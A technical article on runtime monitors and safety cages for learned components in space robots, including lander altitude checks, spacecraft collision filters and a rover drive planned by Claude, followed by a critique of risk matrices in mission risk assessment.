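Software on board a rover can check its learned rock detector against a stereo measurement in a fraction of a second to decide whether to ignore the detector. Waiting for operators to decide may take half a day. ECSS recommends surrounding a learned component with a safety cage, a set of checks that block or replace its output before it can cause a serious failure. The checks only test whether acting on the output would be dangerous, and don't explain the output.

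### Safe, warning and catastrophic states

In a catastrophic state, serious harm has happened or can no longer be prevented. A warning state comes just before a catastrophic state, while there is still time to act. All other states are safe. In an example from ECSS, a component enters a warning state when it is hotter than its recommended range but not yet hot enough to fail.

To build a cage, engineers write down a safety invariant, a condition that must stay true to avoid catastrophe, and add a rule that triggers in the warning states. If a rover tips over at a tilt of 35 degrees, the invariant is that the tilt stays below 35 degrees, and the rule might trigger at 25.

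The rule can either block a change (an inhibition), for example by refusing a command to drive farther up the slope, or force one (an action), for example by backing the rover down. Inhibition is simpler, but it works only if the robot is safe when it does nothing. That is probably true of a rover parked on a slope but not of a lander falling toward the Moon.

For each failure mode in the FMEA, ECSS has engineers ask which interventions could stop it, what monitoring those interventions need, and which would restrict the learned component least. Its examples use quite simple tools.

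| Tool | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Block any command that would raise the pressure in a propulsion pipe above its limit |
| Physical switch | Cut the circuit if the current gets too high |
| Reference sensor | Use temperature sensors to find the spacecraft's sunlit side and check the angle of its solar panels |
| Reference software | Compare a learned estimate of an engine burn with a physics calculation |
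| Calculated bounds | During a rendezvous, reject a learned distance estimate outside the range that a Kalman filter predicts |
| Person with a veto | Have someone check a rocket's mission plan before launch |

### A lunar lander with two altitude estimates

The most detailed ECSS example is a lunar lander, which may crash if its engines fire late. A learned component estimates the distance to the surface, and this estimate determines when the engines fire. In parallel, the cage runs a classical algorithm that is less precise but easier to verify, and compares the two estimates each time.

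If the learned and classical estimates disagree, the software checks whether the current sensor data resemble the training data and selects one estimate. Engineers can also give the classical estimate more weight as the lander nears the ground. With three instruments, the software can resolve disagreements by voting.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the lander is falling at 40 metres per second and its engines can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 40² / (2 × 2) = 400 metres to stop. The learned altitude estimate is 620 metres and the classical one is 480. If the software uses the learned estimate and the classical one is right, the lander will pass the last safe altitude for braking in about two seconds. Using the lower estimate wastes some fuel at worst.

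ECSS says reaction time must drive the design of the cage. If the comparison and the engine start take one second in total, the lander falls another 41 metres and the Moon's gravity speeds it up to 41.6 metres per second. The lowest safe altitude for deciding is then about 474 metres, so a lander at 480 metres has only about 6 metres of margin.

The team must also choose how much disagreement to tolerate. Suppose the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, with standard deviations of 10 metres for the learned estimate and 30 metres for the classical one. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 30²), or about 32 metres.

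| Difference that triggers the cage | False triggers per check | Chance of catching an 80-metre overestimate per check |
|---|---|---|
| 60 metres | 5.8% | 74% |
| 100 metres | 0.16% | 26% |

Tightening the limits on a learned component catches more serious errors but also interrupts the component more often when it is working correctly. In this case, the team can reduce false triggers by triggering only when the learned estimate is the higher of the two, because only an overestimate delays the burn. This change halves the false triggers and still catches just as many of the dangerous errors.

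### Whether to monitor learning with more learning

ECSS sums up its advice on what to put in the safety cage as "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." A second learned component adds its own failure modes, and classical software and hardware are easier to qualify.

The main objection to simple checks is that they may miss perception errors. Suppose a terrain classifier labels soft sand as bedrock. The label is a permitted value and arrives on time, and the stereo height check passes because the sand is flat. To catch the mistake before the rover drives onto the sand, a monitor would have to recognise sand, and the best software for that is probably another neural network.

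*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for learned models that predict a robot's surroundings, warns that a simple check can repeat the learned component's mistake if both use the same corrupted images or map. A tilt sensor or a second type of rangefinder would help more than another calculation on the same images.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) combines an "AI watchdog", which monitors the inside of a neural network to predict when its performance will get worse, with separate guardrails that enforce hard limits on what the spacecraft does.

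This division answers much of the objection. If a learned watchdog can only make the robot more cautious, a false alarm wastes time, and the hard limits still apply if the watchdog misses a hazard. On sand, for example, the watchdog could slow the rover down, and a conventional wheel-slip check could stop it after the first metre. ECSS's advice therefore seems right for the last line of defence but too strict for early warnings.

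### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance applies the same idea to motion control. A monitor checks each command from the learned controller and intervenes before the robot crosses a safety boundary. In the simplest designs, it does this by switching to a fallback controller.

The switch to the fallback controller has to happen while the fallback can still keep the robot safe. The monitor therefore predicts the path the robot would take if it carried out the learned controller's next command and the fallback then took over. If that path stays within the limits, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

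*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes a test in which Abate and colleagues used a monitor of this kind to enforce a line-of-sight limit on a ground-based spacecraft simulator. The survey notes that the monitor's guarantee depends on the model of the spacecraft's motion, the largest disturbance the engineers allowed for, the actuator limits, and a verified set of states from which the fallback works. A robot that grabs a satellite would need new models, because contact changes how both move.

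Other designs adjust the learned command instead of replacing the controller. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, tested filters that select the safe command closest to the one the neural network produced. Their simulated spacecraft inspects another one and must not hit it. The safety margin for a collision is

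h = √(2ad) − v

where a is the greatest possible braking, d is the gap between the spacecraft and v is the closing speed. The inspecting spacecraft weighs 12 kilograms and has 1 newton of thrust along each axis, so a is 1/12 metre per second squared. With a 24-metre gap, it can approach at up to 2 metres per second and still stop in time. With a 6-metre gap, the limit is 1 metre per second.

The filter requires that dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is a function that falls to zero when the margin does. The margin can shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. Take α(h) = 0.2h, an invented choice, and a spacecraft closing at 1.5 metres per second from 24 metres. Ignoring orbital forces:

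1. The margin is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 metres per second, so it may shrink by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 each second.
2. The closing gap alone uses up 0.0625 of this, because the speed limit falls as the gap does.
3. The remaining 0.0375 is the greatest permitted acceleration toward the target, which takes 0.45 newtons of thrust.

If the network commands the full 1 newton, the filter reduces it to 0.45 newtons. At 2 metres per second the margin is zero, and the filter commands full braking.

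The filters in the study enforce six such limits at once, including limits on overall speed and distance from the target. Several spacecraft working together are harder to protect. In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) found no simulated scenario in which one central filter failed to keep a group safe, but found some in which separate filters failed. A separate filter can't control the other spacecraft, which probably explains much of the difference.

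### Whether space processors are fast enough

A filter that takes too long is useless, and processors for space are often slow. Dunlap and colleagues timed a network and several filters on the Unibap iX10, a radiation-tolerant processor. They estimated that the inspection task needs at most ten commands per second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each. The table below gives the average of the middle half of the measured times, and the slowest time.

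| Calculation | Typical time | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | about 0.025 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Filter with a safe region worked out before flight | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Filter that predicts the fallback's path in 10-second steps | 0.5 ms | 0.8 ms |
| The same in 1-second steps | about 5.5 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Filter that checks the state after a fixed time step | 4–15 ms | over 60,000 ms |

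The last filter has to solve a harder type of equation, and the team stopped some runs after 60 seconds. It finished sooner when the network's command was already safe, so it tends to be slowest when the command needs correcting. The 10-second steps save time, but a predicted path could break a limit between two steps without the filter detecting it.

Dunlap and colleagues conclude that every filter except the last is fast enough on all four processors they tested, but their measurements include exceptions. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a commercial board, the filter whose safe region is computed before flight typically took about 4 milliseconds, but one run took 148. So a spacecraft needs a fallback, such as braking, for when the filter responds late. The Jetson tests also used Python and ROS 2 while the iX10 tests used C++, so comparing their times doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware.

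The team had not yet tested the radiation-hardened processors that long missions use. The iX10's clock runs up to 18 times as fast as that of Perseverance's main processor. Scaling by clock speed alone would raise 0.42 milliseconds to about 8 milliseconds, still well within 100. This is only a rough estimate, because older processors usually also do less in each clock cycle.

### AMPLE-GNC and the shield that would not let go

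A more ambitious design, AMPLE-GNC, puts a runtime monitor around a whole set of learned components. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, June 2026) presented the design and tested it on a simulated spacecraft. A runtime shield limits three components: a small language model that turns an operator's instruction into a formal planning language, a verifier that checks the result against constraints, and a learned controller that adapts to actuator faults.

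The shield enforces nine rules about what must hold over time. The program Kind 2 proved that the shield's predictor is sound, which normally means that the predictor never approves a state from which the modelled spacecraft would break a rule. The proof doesn't cover the learned components, and it applies to the real spacecraft only as far as the model matches it.

The shield is necessary because the language model can produce a valid plan that is wrong. The software forces the model's output to follow the grammar of the planning language. But when Shojaei tested the model on unfamiliar phrasings, only 38 percent of its translations exactly matched the reference, or 48 percent after more varied training. The rest also followed the grammar, so a grammar check can't detect these mistakes.

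The controller recovered from 97.8 percent of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4 percent of faults that changed its strength. The best classical adaptive controller recovered from 55 percent of the strength faults, and a standard controller with no fault detection recovered from none. For faults outside the training range, a retrained version recovered in 57 to 67 percent of cases. Training on four times as much data from the same range made it worse, so a wider range of training faults mattered more than a larger number of them.

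The shield initially interfered with the adaptive controller because it used a latching safe-hold, which stays on once triggered. The controller needs a little time to identify the problem, and the spacecraft can appear out of control during that time. If the safe-hold triggers then, it prevents the controller from recovering.

Shojaei solved this by giving the controller a recovery deadline, calculated with conformal prediction. If the controller misses the deadline, the shield intervenes. The controller stayed 94.5 percent autonomous, and the shield still caught failed recoveries. But a deadline calibrated on familiar faults could be too short or too long for an unfamiliar one.

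### Safe-ROS and what a proof leaves out

Most of the logic in a much simpler monitor can be proved correct. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes one built for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores on Earth. The ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate safety program's only job is to stop it when a laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

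A small program between them, the interceptor, receives every speed command. It normally forwards the command unchanged, but replaces it with zero speed when the safety program sends a stop signal.

The team used a model checker to examine every possible run of the safety program and confirmed that whenever the program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They used a second tool, Dafny, to prove that the interceptor sends zero speed whenever a stop is in force. The Dafny proof covers a model of the interceptor, while the robot runs a Python version.

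In simulation, the monitor triggered so often that the team changed the navigation settings to keep planned paths farther from obstacles. It still triggered several times after the change. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels in front of the robot, and the robot stopped every time.

Benjumea and colleagues are open about the gaps:

- "Eventually" sets no deadline. At half a metre per second, a robot covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second.
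- The proofs ignore sensor errors, late messages and imperfect brakes.
- The safety program shares a laser scanner and a computer with the navigation software, though the team intends to separate them.
- Stopping is not always safe, for instance beside a hazard.

Another weakness of the design is that the interceptor forwards commands unless it receives a stop signal, so the robot keeps driving if the safety program crashes or its message gets lost. A rover team could instead use a watchdog that stops the wheels when a regular "clear" signal is missing.

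The researchers point out that a hardware cut-off could do the same job as their single rule. The approach is more useful for responses a cut-off can't provide, such as driving back to a door.

### Conditional value at risk

These monitors need a definite limit, such as 5 centimetres or 2 metres per second. A rover has uncertain information about the ground ahead, so a path may be harmless in most cases but disastrous in a few, and averaging over all the cases can hide those few.

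Suppose a rover's software assigns a path ten equally likely costs, one for each of ten possible versions of the terrain. Eight of the costs are 1, one is 4 and one is 10. The mean is (8 × 1 + 4 + 10) / 10 = 2.2, so the path would pass a limit of 5 on the mean.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes. Suppose a path has a mean loss below 3, and the worst fifth of its outcomes are equally likely losses of 4 and 10. Its CVaR is 7, so a limit of 5 rejects it. A path with a constant loss of 3 has a higher mean loss but a CVaR of only 3, so it passes.

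The general formula for a random cost R is

CVaR_α(R) = min over z of { z + E[max(R − z, 0)] / (1 − α) }

where E means the expected value and 1 − α is the share of worst outcomes, here 0.2. The minimum occurs at z = 4, among other values. Only the cost of 10 exceeds 4, so the expected excess is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the formula gives 4 + 0.6 / 0.2 = 7.

The result depends heavily on the share chosen. Averaging the worst half of the same ten costs gives (10 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 3.4, which is within the limit of 5, but averaging the worst tenth gives 10. A team that reports a CVaR limit therefore has to report the share too. The result also depends on the list of possible terrains. If none of them includes the soft sand, CVaR can't account for it.

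### Risk-Guided Diffusion

*Risk-Guided Diffusion* (Thakker, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at JPL, Caltech and ETH Zurich, uses CVaR to restrict a learned planner. The planner, NoMaD, is a neural network that takes camera images and a picture of the goal and proposes a path as a series of waypoints. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random waypoints and improves them over many small steps. A separate physics-based model maps the ground and calculates the CVaR of crossing it.

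One way to combine the two is to add a penalty for risk at each step. Thakker and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee safety, because the network's pull toward the goal can outweigh a small penalty. A large penalty removes good paths as well as risky ones.

They instead check the path at every step and correct it if its risk exceeds the limit. In the early steps, the software draws new random values until the path passes. Later, it moves the path back toward the previous version, which had already passed. In the last steps, it shrinks the movement toward zero, on the assumption that a robot standing still is safe.

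The team tested the method in simulation and on a four-legged Spot robot at JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor imitation of Martian terrain. They defined a safety failure as the robot falling or stepping on a high-risk hazard.

| Test | Planner | Safety failures | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Retrained NoMaD | 50% | 46.7% |
| Simulation | Retrained NoMaD with a simple filter | 0% | 46.7% |
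| Simulation | Risk-Guided Diffusion | 0% | 50% |
| Mars Yard, easy | Retrained NoMaD | 30% | 70% |
| Mars Yard, easy | Risk-Guided Diffusion | 6.7% | 66.7% |
| Mars Yard, hard | Retrained NoMaD | 48.6% | 25.9% |
| Mars Yard, hard | Risk-Guided Diffusion | 14.3% | 23.1% |

The original NoMaD failed every test. Adding the risk model to a version retrained on about an hour of local driving cut safety failures by a factor of three to five in the Mars Yard and hardly changed how often the robot reached its goal.

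The results don't show that the elaborate method is necessary, because the simple filter, which cuts off a path just before its first predicted collision, did about as well in simulation. The paper gives no results for the filter in the Mars Yard. Thakker and colleagues acknowledge that their gain over the filter is modest and attribute this to the network, which rarely proposes a different way around an obstacle and tends to lose its goal after a detour.

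On the hard course, 14 percent of runs still ended in a safety failure, which would be far too high for a rover that nobody can rescue. The method is meant to keep every path within the risk limit, but the limit applies to the predicted risk, so an error in the map or a badly placed foot can still cause a fall.

### Checking a drive before upload

When a robot can wait, people on Earth can check its plans with more computing power and data than it has onboard. The Perseverance team did this in December 2025 for the two drives planned with generative AI. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes some of how the checks worked.

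The Claude model built the route in ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. JPL's virtual replica of the rover then predicted its position and any hazards along the route, and the rover's human drivers reviewed the plan.

The drivers made only minor changes, according to Anthropic, which developed the model. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that the model had not received showed sand ripples on both sides more clearly than the overhead images did, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. Sand is a serious danger for a rover. NASA's Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

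The correction depended on a second source of information because a simulation can confirm that a route suits the rover and the mapped terrain, but can't detect ripples missing from the map. On Mars, AutoNav provided another check between the waypoints. NASA JPL says that human planners usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart to avoid hazards, so each stretch that AutoNav handles alone is fairly short.

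All of these checks except AutoNav's took place before the rover started driving. Checking in advance suits a route across ground that hardly changes overnight, but it wouldn't work for a lander or a docking robot, which must respond within seconds.

### False interventions and unsafe switching

A monitor can itself endanger the robot. ECSS warns that switching from the learned component to the backup can take the system through unsafe states. A rover that stops halfway across soft sand may sink, and a spacecraft that abandons a docking at the last moment may drift into its target. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* makes a similar point about capturing a satellite, where the robot must be able to hold still or back away throughout. It therefore has to slow down or take another measurement while it still has room to retreat.

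False interventions make this worse, because each one is another switch. Suppose a rover makes 200 drives, over which its learned planner has a 2 percent chance of wrecking it. A monitor catches 95 percent of the dangerous errors, which lowers that chance to 0.1 percent. But it also stops the rover needlessly on one drive in 50, or four times in all, and each stop has a 1 percent chance of leaving the rover stuck permanently. The chance of losing the rover to a needless stop is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent, so in this invented example the monitor roughly doubles the total risk, from 2 percent to about 4 percent.

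The team could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real errors. Improving the response would be better. If the rover reversed along its own tracks instead of stopping, and this cut the danger of each intervention to one in 1,000, the total risk would fall to about 0.5 percent.

The team can also train the learned component to trigger the cage less often. ECSS suggests penalizing outputs during training when they come close to the cage's limits. Retraining may change how often the model triggers the cage, so the team should run each new version on recorded drives and count the interventions before sending it to the rover.

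## Where risk matrices mislead

An undetected rock or a needless stop can end a rover's mission, and the team has limited time and money to prevent either. Teams often decide which risk to reduce first by comparing levels in a matrix or by multiplying ranks. Either method can put the smaller risk first. A team can also overlook a serious total risk when each risk in the register is modest.

### Cox's results and what they assume

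*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 percent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two hazards can get the same rating even if one is many times worse, which Cox calls range compression. A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher, because the largest risks at one level often exceed the smallest at the level above. Two people can also give the same hazard opposite ratings.

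Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* sets out the assumptions that risk is likelihood multiplied by consequence, or the average loss, and that for random pairs the two are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Most hazards in a space project are improbable, so the 10 percent figure doesn't transfer directly to a NASA matrix. NASA also deliberately gives extra weight to rare disasters, so some departures from average loss are intentional. But ties and wrong rankings can occur under any distribution, because every cell covers a range of risks and the ranges overlap.

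Cox's most serious result concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as their consequence rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the example, which uses a matrix with only two ranks on each axis. A risk is high if both ranks are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Likelihood and consequence always add up to the same number. If that number is 0.75 and the ranks divide at 0.5, three of the possible hazards are:

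| Hazard | Likelihood | Consequence | Level | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Moderate in both | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| Rare and severe | 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.09 |

Every medium hazard on this line has an average loss below 0.125, and every low one has an average loss of at least 0.125. A team that used the matrix to rank a medium hazard against a low one would therefore always be wrong, while guessing at random would be right half the time.

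Vatanpour and colleagues expect such negative correlations to be common, because risk managers work hardest on severe hazards and so make them rarer. The invented lunar register follows roughly the same pattern. However, a negative correlation does not always produce wrong rankings. The researchers rated 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, yet every infection at the medium level was a larger risk than every infection at the low level. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added artificial infections from a curve fitted to the data. Range compression was easier to find, since the low level contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

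### Why multiplying ranks is not arithmetic

Likelihood and consequence ranks are ordinal. An event ranked 4 for likelihood is more likely than one ranked 3, but the ranks don't show by how much. A team could relabel the five ranks as 1, 2, 5, 17 and 40 without changing their order, but most of the products of likelihood and consequence ranks would change.

The formula used to combine likelihood and consequence can change which risk ranks first. For example, if risk A has likelihood 5 and consequence 1, and risk B has likelihood 2 and consequence 3, multiplying the scores ranks B first (6 to 5), but adding them ranks A first (6 to 5).

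| Method | Risk A | Risk B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the ranks | 5 | 6 | B |
| Add the ranks | 6 | 5 | A |
| Number the ranks from 1 (worst) to 5, then multiply | 5 | 12 | A, because a low score is now worse |

Adding and multiplying prioritize these two risks differently, although Talbot (2017) claims in *What's right with risk matrices?* that both methods give the same priorities. Some papers also number from the worst end. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of research on the oil and gas industry, reports that five of 30 papers with risk matrices did this.

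*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and sorts them by the assessment stage at which they arise. The rover examples are invented.

| Stage | Krisper's problems | Rover example |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the factors | Missing, correlated, irrelevant or nonlinear factors | The team leaves out speed, though a faster rover has less time to stop |
| Rate each factor | Ordinal scales, arbitrary scale design, range compression, vague wording, lost uncertainty, jumps at boundaries, bias, inconsistent judgement | Two engineers disagree about whether losing three sites is "moderate" |
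| Combine the ratings | Undefined arithmetic, arbitrary formulas, one dominant factor, ignored correlations | The team multiplies two ranks and gets 12, a number with no unit |
| Rank the results | Arbitrary thresholds, inconsistent levels, incoherent scores, ties, reversals, unknown confidence | A score of 12 needs action and a score of 10 does not |
| Decide | A false impression of benefit, late feedback | The rover lands four years after the team scored its risks |

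Krisper wants to replace matrices with quantitative methods and works in a group that is developing such a method. Krisper accepts that some of these problems would remain. A team using a probability model can also overlook a factor, and may wait just as long to find out whether its estimates were right.

Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 6 on the risk matrix and the plane 4, although the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. Krisper mistakenly gives the car's total as about 100 litres a year, which makes the ranking error look smaller than it is.

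### A tie, a reversal and a hidden total

The same errors occur on a scale that a rover team might use. On this scale, likelihood rank 3 runs from 0.001 to 0.01 and rank 4 from 0.01 to 0.1, as in the lunar register. Consequence rank 3 is a loss of 10 to 30 percent of the mission's value, and rank 4 is a loss of more than 30 and up to 90 percent.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Ranks | Score | Average loss |
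|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed boulder | 0.009 | 80% | 3 × 4 | 12 | 0.72% |
| Late map | 0.012 | 15% | 4 × 3 | 12 | 0.18% |
| Wrong position | 0.009 | 30% | 3 × 3 | 9 | 0.27% |
| Needless stop | 0.011 | 10% | 4 × 3 | 12 | 0.11% |

The missed boulder and the late map both score 12, but the missed boulder's average loss is four times the late map's. The needless stop scores 12 and the wrong position scores 9, although the needless stop's average loss is less than half the wrong position's. This happens because the wrong position is near the top of its cell and the needless stop is near the bottom of its own. If a new estimate lowered the likelihood of a needless stop from 0.011 to 0.0099, its score would drop to 9, the same as the wrong position's.

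NASA's Ames matrix gives all four pairs of ranks a medium level. A team that reads only the level would avoid the reversal but have no way to choose among the four pairs. Each pair's cell covers a thirtyfold range of average loss.

The third error is reading the rows one at a time. Suppose a register lists twelve independent risks, each with a likelihood of 0.009, which is rank 3. Each event would make the rover lose one survey site, which is consequence 2 in the register, so the Ames matrix would rate all twelve rows low. But the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.991¹², or 10.3 percent. That is likelihood rank 5, which the matrix rates medium when the consequence is 2.

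The likelihood scale in Kayali's *Risk Management & Communication*, a presentation from JPL's safety office, would obscure the total likelihood even more. Its rank 1 covers everything below 1 percent, so all twelve risks would have the lowest rank, while their total would have rank 3.

A team can also make a risk look smaller by splitting it. A 1.2 percent chance of losing one site scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for consequence, which makes it a medium risk. If the team records it as three separate causes with a 0.4 percent chance each, the register shows three low risks, although the rover is no safer.

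### What learned components add

These problems affect valves and motors too, but a learned component makes the inputs to the matrix less reliable. *Risk Identification and Visualization in a Concurrent Engineering Team Environment* (Hihn, Chattopadhyay and Shishko, 2017), first presented in 2010, describes JPL teams that assess early mission designs. It reports that engineers find likelihood the harder of the two ranks to estimate, and it calls their likelihood scores "educated guesses", usually based on similar missions. A new rock detector has no similar missions to base a guess on, and showing by test that a failure is rare takes a great many trials.

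An update can also make several rows out of date at once. Suppose retraining makes a detector more cautious, and the probability of a damaging miss falls from 0.012 to 0.006 while the probability of a harmful needless stop rises from 0.004 to 0.012. The two risks have swapped likelihood ranks. An ordinary matrix does not show which version of the detector its ranks describe, so the register should record the version beside each score.

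Hazards listed separately may have the same cause. A dusty camera could make the detector miss a rock and also spoil the position estimate, so multiplying the two probabilities would badly understate the chance of both errors. This matters most when the rover can survive either error alone but not both.

A shared cause can make it less likely that anything goes wrong but increase the damage when something does. If all twelve of the 0.9 percent risks had one cause and always occurred together, the chance of at least one occurring would fall from 10.3 to 0.9 percent, but any occurrence would bring all twelve losses. The average number of events is 0.108 either way, and a matrix looks the same for both missions.

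A single cell can also hide how little the team knows. The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes chance in the events themselves from imperfect knowledge about them, which it calls epistemic uncertainty. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the landing site resembles the training images. The probability of a damaging miss is 0.002 if it does and 0.15 if it does not. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.0168, which is rank 4. But the two possible values belong in ranks 3 and 5, so the rank in the register is wrong in either case.

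A motor with a well-documented failure probability of 0.0168 would get the same likelihood rank as the detector. More testing would hardly change the motor's estimate, but a few hundred images of the landing site might settle which of the two values applies to the detector. The matrix doesn't show this difference, which should affect how the team spends its test budget.

### The case for keeping matrices

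Talbot, who helped build a commercial tool for making risk matrices, argues that they rank risks by priority and were never meant to be precise. They get people talking, keep a workshop focused and show managers many risks at a glance. In a hypothetical example, assessors rate an injury from a leaking kitchen pipe as unlikely, then check the incident reports and find more than seven cases in ten years. Checking the reports was the useful step, and they did it because they had to choose a rank.

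Talbot also argues that most of Cox's objections apply only when a team uses a matrix alone. If the team also writes precise risk statements, defines its ranks and compares costs and benefits separately, Talbot argues, a risk's exact position among the top ten hardly matters. Vatanpour and colleagues are much more critical, but they also advise against abandoning matrices. They would let the results inform a decision but not determine it.

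In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox calls the assumption that matrices at least screen out minor risks "not necessarily justified", because it fails when likelihood and consequence are negatively correlated. Researchers whose work JPT summarises also looked for a published study showing that matrices improve decisions and found none. This doesn't prove that matrices do harm, since few people seem to have tested whether they help.

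The defence of risk matrices is persuasive when they are used for discussion and display. It is weaker when they are used for screening, because risks dropped after a quick rating get no further analysis that could reveal a mistake. A rover team could reasonably use a matrix to decide which risks to discuss first, but it should estimate the actual probability and loss before it closes a risk or moves money from one risk to another.

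### How JPL and NASA handle the total

One of the JPL groups that Hihn and colleagues describe compares 10 to 20 possible designs for the same mission, so it needs a total risk for each. At first it treated the matrix scores as real numbers, assumed the risks were independent, and calculated an expected loss of science. The group later recognised that this arithmetic isn't valid for ordinal scores. It now ranks designs by their number of red (high) risks, and breaks ties by the number of yellow (medium) risks, then green (low) ones.

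Counting is valid for ordinal data, but it can still give odd results. A design with one red risk ranks below a design with twenty yellow ones, whatever the probabilities. The count also depends on how finely each engineer divides the risks. Engineers were also reluctant to report red risks. They usually removed the red rating by naming a mitigation, with little analysis of whether it would work or add new risks.

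NASA's 2024 handbook goes further. Dezfuli and colleagues write that assessing a risk by placing it in a 5 × 5 matrix on mostly qualitative criteria "can no longer be considered valid". Teams may still use a matrix to display risks that they have assessed in another way. The handbook starts from the mission's objectives:

1. Set a requirement, such as reaching six survey sites, and the highest acceptable probability of missing it.
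2. Estimate how many significant risks threaten that requirement. In past projects there have usually been about ten or fewer.
3. Divide the acceptable probability by that number to get a limit for each risk.
4. Compare each risk with its limit, and assess the total separately.

If the team accepts a 10 percent chance of missing the requirement and lists ten risks, each may contribute up to 1 percent. Ten independent risks at that limit give a combined chance of 9.6 percent. With twelve risks, the limit falls to 0.83 percent. Twelve risks of 0.9 percent would each exceed that limit, so the team would notice a problem that it could miss in the matrix.

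The division is also safe when risks have a common cause, provided that each risk alone would make the mission miss the requirement. The probability that at least one event happens cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. The rule is less dependable for losses that add up. A rover might still meet its requirement after losing any one site but miss it after losing seven. Dezfuli and colleagues test the rule on cumulative costs but say that their examples do not prove it in general, so they require a separate assessment of the total.

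The handbook warns that a total calculated from the register is systematically too low because it omits risks that nobody has listed. It recommends adding a margin based on signs such as complexity, novelty and schedule pressure. Its data on JPL's robotic missions show that failed and impaired projects tended to have too little money for their complexity. A rover's first learned detector is novel, but those data don't provide a figure for the margin learned software needs.

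### The Webb telescope's two risks

Engineers can assess a system's total risk without failure records, as they did for NASA's James Webb Space Telescope. No similar telescope had flown, and nobody could test the complete observatory on Earth in the weightlessness and temperatures of space. In December 2020, a year before launch, the director of Goddard Space Flight Center asked Jesse Leitner and Tupper Hyde, who were not on the project team, to assess the telescope's overall risk. They describe the assessment in *How NASA Decided Webb Was Ready* (Aerospace America, 2022).

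The register held many risks about unfolding the telescope and its sunshield, and most of them overlapped. Leitner and Hyde therefore combined them into two risks instead of multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent. Both risks had the same cause, an interaction that ground tests had failed to reveal. One was a moderate loss of performance (likelihood 2, consequence 3), and the other was a failed deployment that would end the mission (likelihood 1, consequence 5).

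Considering the test problems together also supported the project's plan to launch without another trial deployment of the sunshield. Leitner and Hyde concluded that gravity and repeated handling were causing a growing share of the faults, so another trial would probably raise the risk, although the new fault in each trial had seemed to justify one more. NASA did not run another trial, and the sunshield opened correctly in space. As with Goddard's optocouplers, one success is weak evidence for the ranks. The method suits a rover with a learned detector, where several rows may also depend on one question, such as whether the test images resemble the Moon.

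### What better scales can repair

Numerical ranges remove much of the vague wording, and changing the risk levels of a few cells can remove the worst contradictions. Cox's minimum requirement, as Eight to Late explains it, is that every risk in a high cell must be greater than every risk in a low one. The Ames matrix narrowly fails this test on its ordinary scale. A 99 percent chance of losing 1.9 percent of the success criteria is a low risk, with an average loss of 1.88 percent. An 11 percent chance of losing 16 percent is a high risk, although its average loss is smaller, at 1.76 percent.

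Raising two low cells to medium (likelihood 5 with consequence 1, and likelihood 3 with consequence 2) would fix this, though the team would then have more medium risks to manage. No set of levels can make the matrix agree exactly with average loss. A lower likelihood can offset a higher consequence, so risks with the same average loss lie along a curve, but the cell borders are horizontal and vertical.

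Narrower ranks reduce ties and reversals. Suppose each rank covers a doubling, such as a likelihood of 0.008 to 0.016 or a loss of 20 to 40 percent, and the team adds ranks instead of multiplying them. Adding is valid because each step up either scale doubles the risk. All four risks in the rover example then have the same likelihood rank. The missed boulder scores two points more than the late map, and the wrong position scores one point more than the needless stop, so both errors disappear. Tied risks can still differ by up to a factor of four, and risks within a factor of two of each other can still be ranked in the wrong order.

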